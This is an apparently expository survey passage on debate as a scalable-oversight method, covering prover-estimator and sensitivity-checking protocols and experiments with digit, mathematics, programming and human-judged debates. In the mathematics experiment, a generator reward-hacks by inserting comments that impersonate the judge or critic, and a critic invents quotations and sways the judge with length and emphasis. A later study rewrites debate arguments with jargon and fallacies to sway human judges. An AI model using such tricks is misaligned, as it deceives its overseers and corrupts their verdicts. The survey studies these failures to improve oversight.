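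If the prover correctly names the direction of the estimator's error, it earns a reward in proportion to that error, and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, the human's judgment determines the error. In earlier rounds, the protocol compares the probability of a claim with the probabilities the estimator gives to the claim's parts. Later rounds carry more weight, so an honest prover can recover what it lost to an estimator that lied early.

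Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. To earn much, the prover would have to point to a subclaim for which this estimate is badly wrong, and it can't, because it doesn't know which one is false either. So the estimator no longer has to find the flaw, and the prover gains nothing from hiding it.

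The guarantee for honest provers assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that its argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, at least a quarter of those would have to be flawed to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability because an error in the earlier definition had invalidated the main theorem.

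Under these assumptions, an honest prover earns a positive reward on average against any estimator. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can limit the prover's average reward to the value of its correct answers plus a small error term, even if the argument is unstable. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, so each step must have few subclaims. The protocol thus removes the advantage of obfuscation, but it also rejects true answers for which the prover has only unstable arguments.

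*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried to train language models to play this game using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. The models were small by current standards, with one to eight billion parameters, and the questions were about long texts. Larger models took the place of the human judge. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear trend, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

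Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach. Their evidence is weak. The prover hardly changed from its starting point, so the experiment mainly shows that training had little effect on it. They also trained the estimator to match correct labels for the subclaims instead of giving it the opposite of the prover's reward, so the game differed from the one in the theorem. They acknowledge that they did not measure obfuscation. Other forms of debate have been easier to train. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes mathematics tasks where debate helped prevent a model from learning to please the judge with wrong answers.

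### Checking how sensitive an argument is

The later protocol by Li and colleagues needs no probability estimates and makes honesty the best policy on each individual question. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If this sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the second debater draws one subclaim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d steps, a human judges a single claim.

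The second debater needs to know how the argument fits together, but not which subclaims are false. If the original answer is wrong, one run exposes it with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Suppose each claim rests on 99 published papers, two-thirds of which support it, and the argument is three steps deep (d = 3). With ρ = 4, a single run catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64, and about 190 runs are enough to catch it with 95% probability. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million. But if only 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, a single bad paper would overturn it, and the first debater loses for relying on a fragile majority.

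Like prover-estimator debate, the protocol assumes that an honest debater can find a stable argument and answer every subclaim in it, and that the human judges the final claim correctly. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only through verdicts, because the number of verdicts needed grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ.

This limit also applies to the bridge. When a conclusion requires all five checks to pass, one error overturns it, and ρ is 5, the highest possible value for five subclaims. ρ is also 5 when the question is whether an odd number of checks pass. For such arguments, random checking saves no work compared with checking every part, much as feature debate needs enough rounds for one debater to reveal every relevant feature. The new protocols can help only if the debater finds a less fragile argument for the same answer.

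## Three uses of debate games and how they have done in tests

Kovařík's post describes three uses for debate games, labelled A, B and C. They differ in who asks for the debate and what happens to the result.

Use A is answer verification. Someone already has an answer, perhaps their own best guess or the output of an AI system they can't inspect, and has two debaters argue for and against it. Alternatively, they generate many rival answers and debate the original against each. If the original loses any of these debates, they discard it, having learned from the debate what was wrong with it. Kovařík counts the researcher Stuart Armstrong's idea of a devil's advocate AI as an example of this use.

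Use B is training via debate. It suits questions where nobody can score an answer in isolation, but a judge can tell which of two answers is better by examining some detail of each. The system in training picks promising answers, debates them against itself and learns from the outcomes, much as AlphaZero learned from playing itself.

In use C, a person has one question and two strong AI systems. Each system gives an answer, a debate decides which is better, and the winning system gets a reward. The debaters can be these two systems or different ones. Because both systems know the rules in advance, the hope is that both give good answers, possibly the same one. The person could then use either answer without waiting for the verdict. Kovařík knew of no existing example.

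B and C are similar, and a system might use B to prepare for C. But in C, a human asks for the debate and judges it, and the systems choose answers to win. In B, the learning system sets up the debates itself, a program probably judges them, and the system chooses the answers it can learn most from, which may include some it expects to lose with.

### Does a high tpl make a use succeed?

Kovařík conjectures that a use succeeds if and only if the tpl is high. This fits C best, because the systems choose their answers strategically and the person may adopt either one. If the systems play an equilibrium, the tpl is an estimate of the chance that the adopted answer is true. The systems must also pursue the reward, expect the debate to take place, and predict what will convince the judge without having practised on the question.

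For A, the conjecture can fail in both directions. Suppose again that Alaska is the right holiday destination. Hawaii beats Alaska by 0.05, Alaska beats Bali by 0.05, and Bali beats Hawaii by 1. Optimal debaters choose Alaska ten times out of eleven, so the tpl is 0.91. But Alaska loses to Hawaii, so discarding every answer that loses a debate would discard the right one. In the earlier example where Alaska ties with Hawaii, the tpl is 3/4, but verification works perfectly because Alaska never loses and each wrong answer loses to some rival.

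Verification also needs someone to propose a strong rival answer. Even if the truth beats every other answer, a false answer survives when nobody proposes a rival that can beat it. If each generated rival has a 5% chance of exposing the false answer, twenty rivals will all fail to expose it 36% of the time. Adding rivals also raises the risk of rejecting a true answer. If the judge independently gets 5% of debates wrong, a true answer has only a 36% chance of surviving twenty of them.

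For B, the equilibrium is where training should end up, but training may never get there. To get there, the system has to propose the true answer at least occasionally, and the debaters have to be skilled enough to defend it. But B can tolerate many wrong verdicts if they don't all favour the same mistake, because a model learns from many examples at once.

### Debates about digits and clothes

Irving and colleagues trained a judge that named the right handwritten digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random nonzero pixels, and 48.2% of the time when shown four. When two debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to a digit, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. Irving and colleagues averaged three games for each lie to reduce the effect of lucky searches by the liar. Without averaging, the honest player won 87.7% of the time with six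 pixels and 83.8% with four.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of debate. With random pixels, the judge chooses among ten digits, but in a debate with commitment it only compares two, although the liar gets to try all nine wrong digits. Without commitment, the judge chooses among all ten digits both with random pixels and in debate, and accuracy rises less, from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. Random pixels are also an easy baseline to beat. A harder test would compare debate with a single agent that picks pixels to support its own answer.

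The AI Safety Camp team repeated the experiment and got similar results. They also tried ten pixels, and the honest player won more often when the judge saw more of the image. To vary the debaters' skill, they changed the number of rollouts, the continuations that the search tries before each move, from 0 (random moves) to 100,000. Stronger search takes more computing, so they tested random debaters on 10,000 images but debaters with 10,000 or 100,000 rollouts on only 100. With 100 images, a win rate can easily be off by five percentage points or more, which may explain why the measured rate dropped from 10,000 to 100,000 rollouts.

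Going second gave weak debaters a huge advantage, but this mostly disappeared as their search got stronger. Kovařík concludes that reacting to the opponent isn't decisive in this game, and conjectures that going second helps weak debaters because their search doesn't have to look as many moves ahead. A large effect of speaking order can therefore come from unskilled debaters as well as from a flaw in the rules.

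The team also ran the game on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The honest player won somewhat less often in every setting. These images have more non-black pixels, and Kovařík estimates that the game tree branches about ten times as much. The same number of rollouts therefore covers a smaller part of the tree, so the lower win rates may reflect weaker play rather than a game that favours the truth less.

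### Training a classifier without labels

The team then built a prototype of use B, which trained a neural network to recognise digits from whole images without showing it the correct labels:

1. The network predicts a label for an image.
2. One debater defends this label against an opponent that doesn't commit to a digit, in front of a judge that sees six pixels.
3. If the label wins, the network's weights move towards it. If it loses, they stay as they are.

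Training was stable, and the network was right significantly more often than an honest player won the debates it learned from. Kovařík thinks this is probably because some of the wrong verdicts cancelled out. If the judge mistakes one 5 for an 8 but gets most similar images right, the network mostly learns the right label.

The debaters used only 100 rollouts, and Kovařík notes that this gives about the same performance as training on random debates. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn from unreliable verdicts, but it hardly tests whether skilled debating improves those verdicts. The experiment also depends indirectly on labels, because this kind of judge first learns to recognise digits from labelled images.

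### Training language models by debate

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) reported a much larger test of use B. A generator solves a mathematics problem, and a critic argues that the solution is wrong. Like the uncommitted opponent in the digit experiment, the critic never has to defend an answer of its own. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns both roles, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acts as the judge and doesn't learn. The judge votes eight times on each solution. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

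They compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the same judge scores the solution without hearing a critic. Under RLAIF, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. One trick, inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, appeared about 90% of the time when the generator was 30% of the way through training. With debate, the judge's verdicts matched the truth for much longer, and the generator's accuracy stayed near its peak.

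Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with RLAIF. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is modest, but the stability matters for use B because nobody can see when accuracy has peaked and training should stop on questions without known answers.

When post-training used only comparisons, with the judge seeing two solutions side by side and no arguments, the generator learned to exploit the judge even faster than under RLAIF. The judge in this experiment still needed a critic, even though comparing two solutions may be easier than scoring either one.

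The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though the critic still used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. In a blog post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers accept that a critic may lie, because after training they keep only the generator's first answer. They are more concerned that the word limit may also suppress valid objections.

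When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to invent quotations. Letting the generator reply to the critique then raised its accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, replies gave no advantage.

It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary experiments, critics that didn't learn gave results similar to or worse than RLAIF. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. By contrast, it found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting better critiques gave no significant further gain. The paper tested only 28 questions in its main experiments and turned off the debaters' private reasoning,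 so it could have missed a small benefit from better critiques.

### Checking answers with weaker models

Use A needs no training, only a judge that gives better verdicts after hearing the arguments. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of two-answer questions. In their "open debate", one debater defends the answer it would have given by itself, and the other defends the alternative. They compared this with open consultancy, where a single model argues for its preferred answer and the judge can question it.

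In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the model had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In open debate, the judge did slightly worse when the debater was right but was much better at noticing when it was wrong. This supports using an opponent to check answers, but the experiment covers only part of the post's answering phase, because the debater defended the answer it thought was true, whereas Kovařík's debaters choose the answer they expect to win.

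Kenton and colleagues also let the judge answer without help. Debate clearly did better than this when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but it gave little or no advantage when everyone had the same information. The models are now old, but later experiments have also found that a critic doesn't always help.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree with a proposed solution. Their tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and the judge saw both the problem and the solution. They scored the judge on how well it recognised correct and incorrect solutions, weighting both equally. The table shows how much this score changed when they added a critic to a model arguing for its own solution.

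| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the two were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them. Because there were only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis. If it holds, someone who wants to use debate for verification could first test the critic and the judge on questions with known answers.

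### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

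The improvement is substantial, but 57.6% is still low for verification, since guessing would give 50%. Combining judges helped. When small groups voted, with more weight given to more confident members, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate gave no significant further benefit.

Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the change was not statistically significant. The contrast with humans is partly due to the questions. Many of the models had probably learned the facts in training, so debate could improve their accuracy less.

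These results are a reason for concern about use B, which will probably depend on AI judges. They don't contradict the DeepMind experiment, which tested whether a critic keeps a judge reliable while a model trains against it. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters fixed positions and did not train them. Their judges also had to decide factual questions, which are harder to check from the arguments alone than the steps of a calculation.

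Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to add jargon, logical fallacies, length or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. This shifted verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). No technique had a statistically significant effect on its own.

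Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and hadn't moved any of them the other way. This selection probably makes the effect larger than that of average jargon or padding. But a debater trained to win would also keep the jargon and padding that worked. In self-play, both sides could learn the same techniques, and the experiment doesn't measure how much their effects would cancel out.

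### Cost compared with other methods

The DeepMind experiment gives some evidence on competitiveness, the third of the post's open problems. Debate took more training steps to reach its peak than RLAIF. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. Using separate models for the two roles would have doubled the memory needed for weights. These drawbacks apply only to training, and the finished model needs no more compute to answer than before.

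If a program can check the answers, training on them directly is simpler and, in this experiment, more accurate. Debate has to do well against other methods on tasks that a program can't check, such as open-ended research. The DeepMind researchers haven't yet shown that their results carry over to these tasks.

In use A, every answer needs its own debate, but the debate can be short. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave almost all the benefit and that further replies made no measurable difference. The DeepMind results suggest that replies are worth adding when the judge is weak.

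Human judges are expensive at the scale of training. Liu and colleagues paid each participant $4.50 to judge one debate, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict. At the base rate, a million verdicts would cost $4.5 million. Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts, so that people would judge only some of the debates. Use C needs just one debate per question, so a human judge or even a small panel could be affordable.
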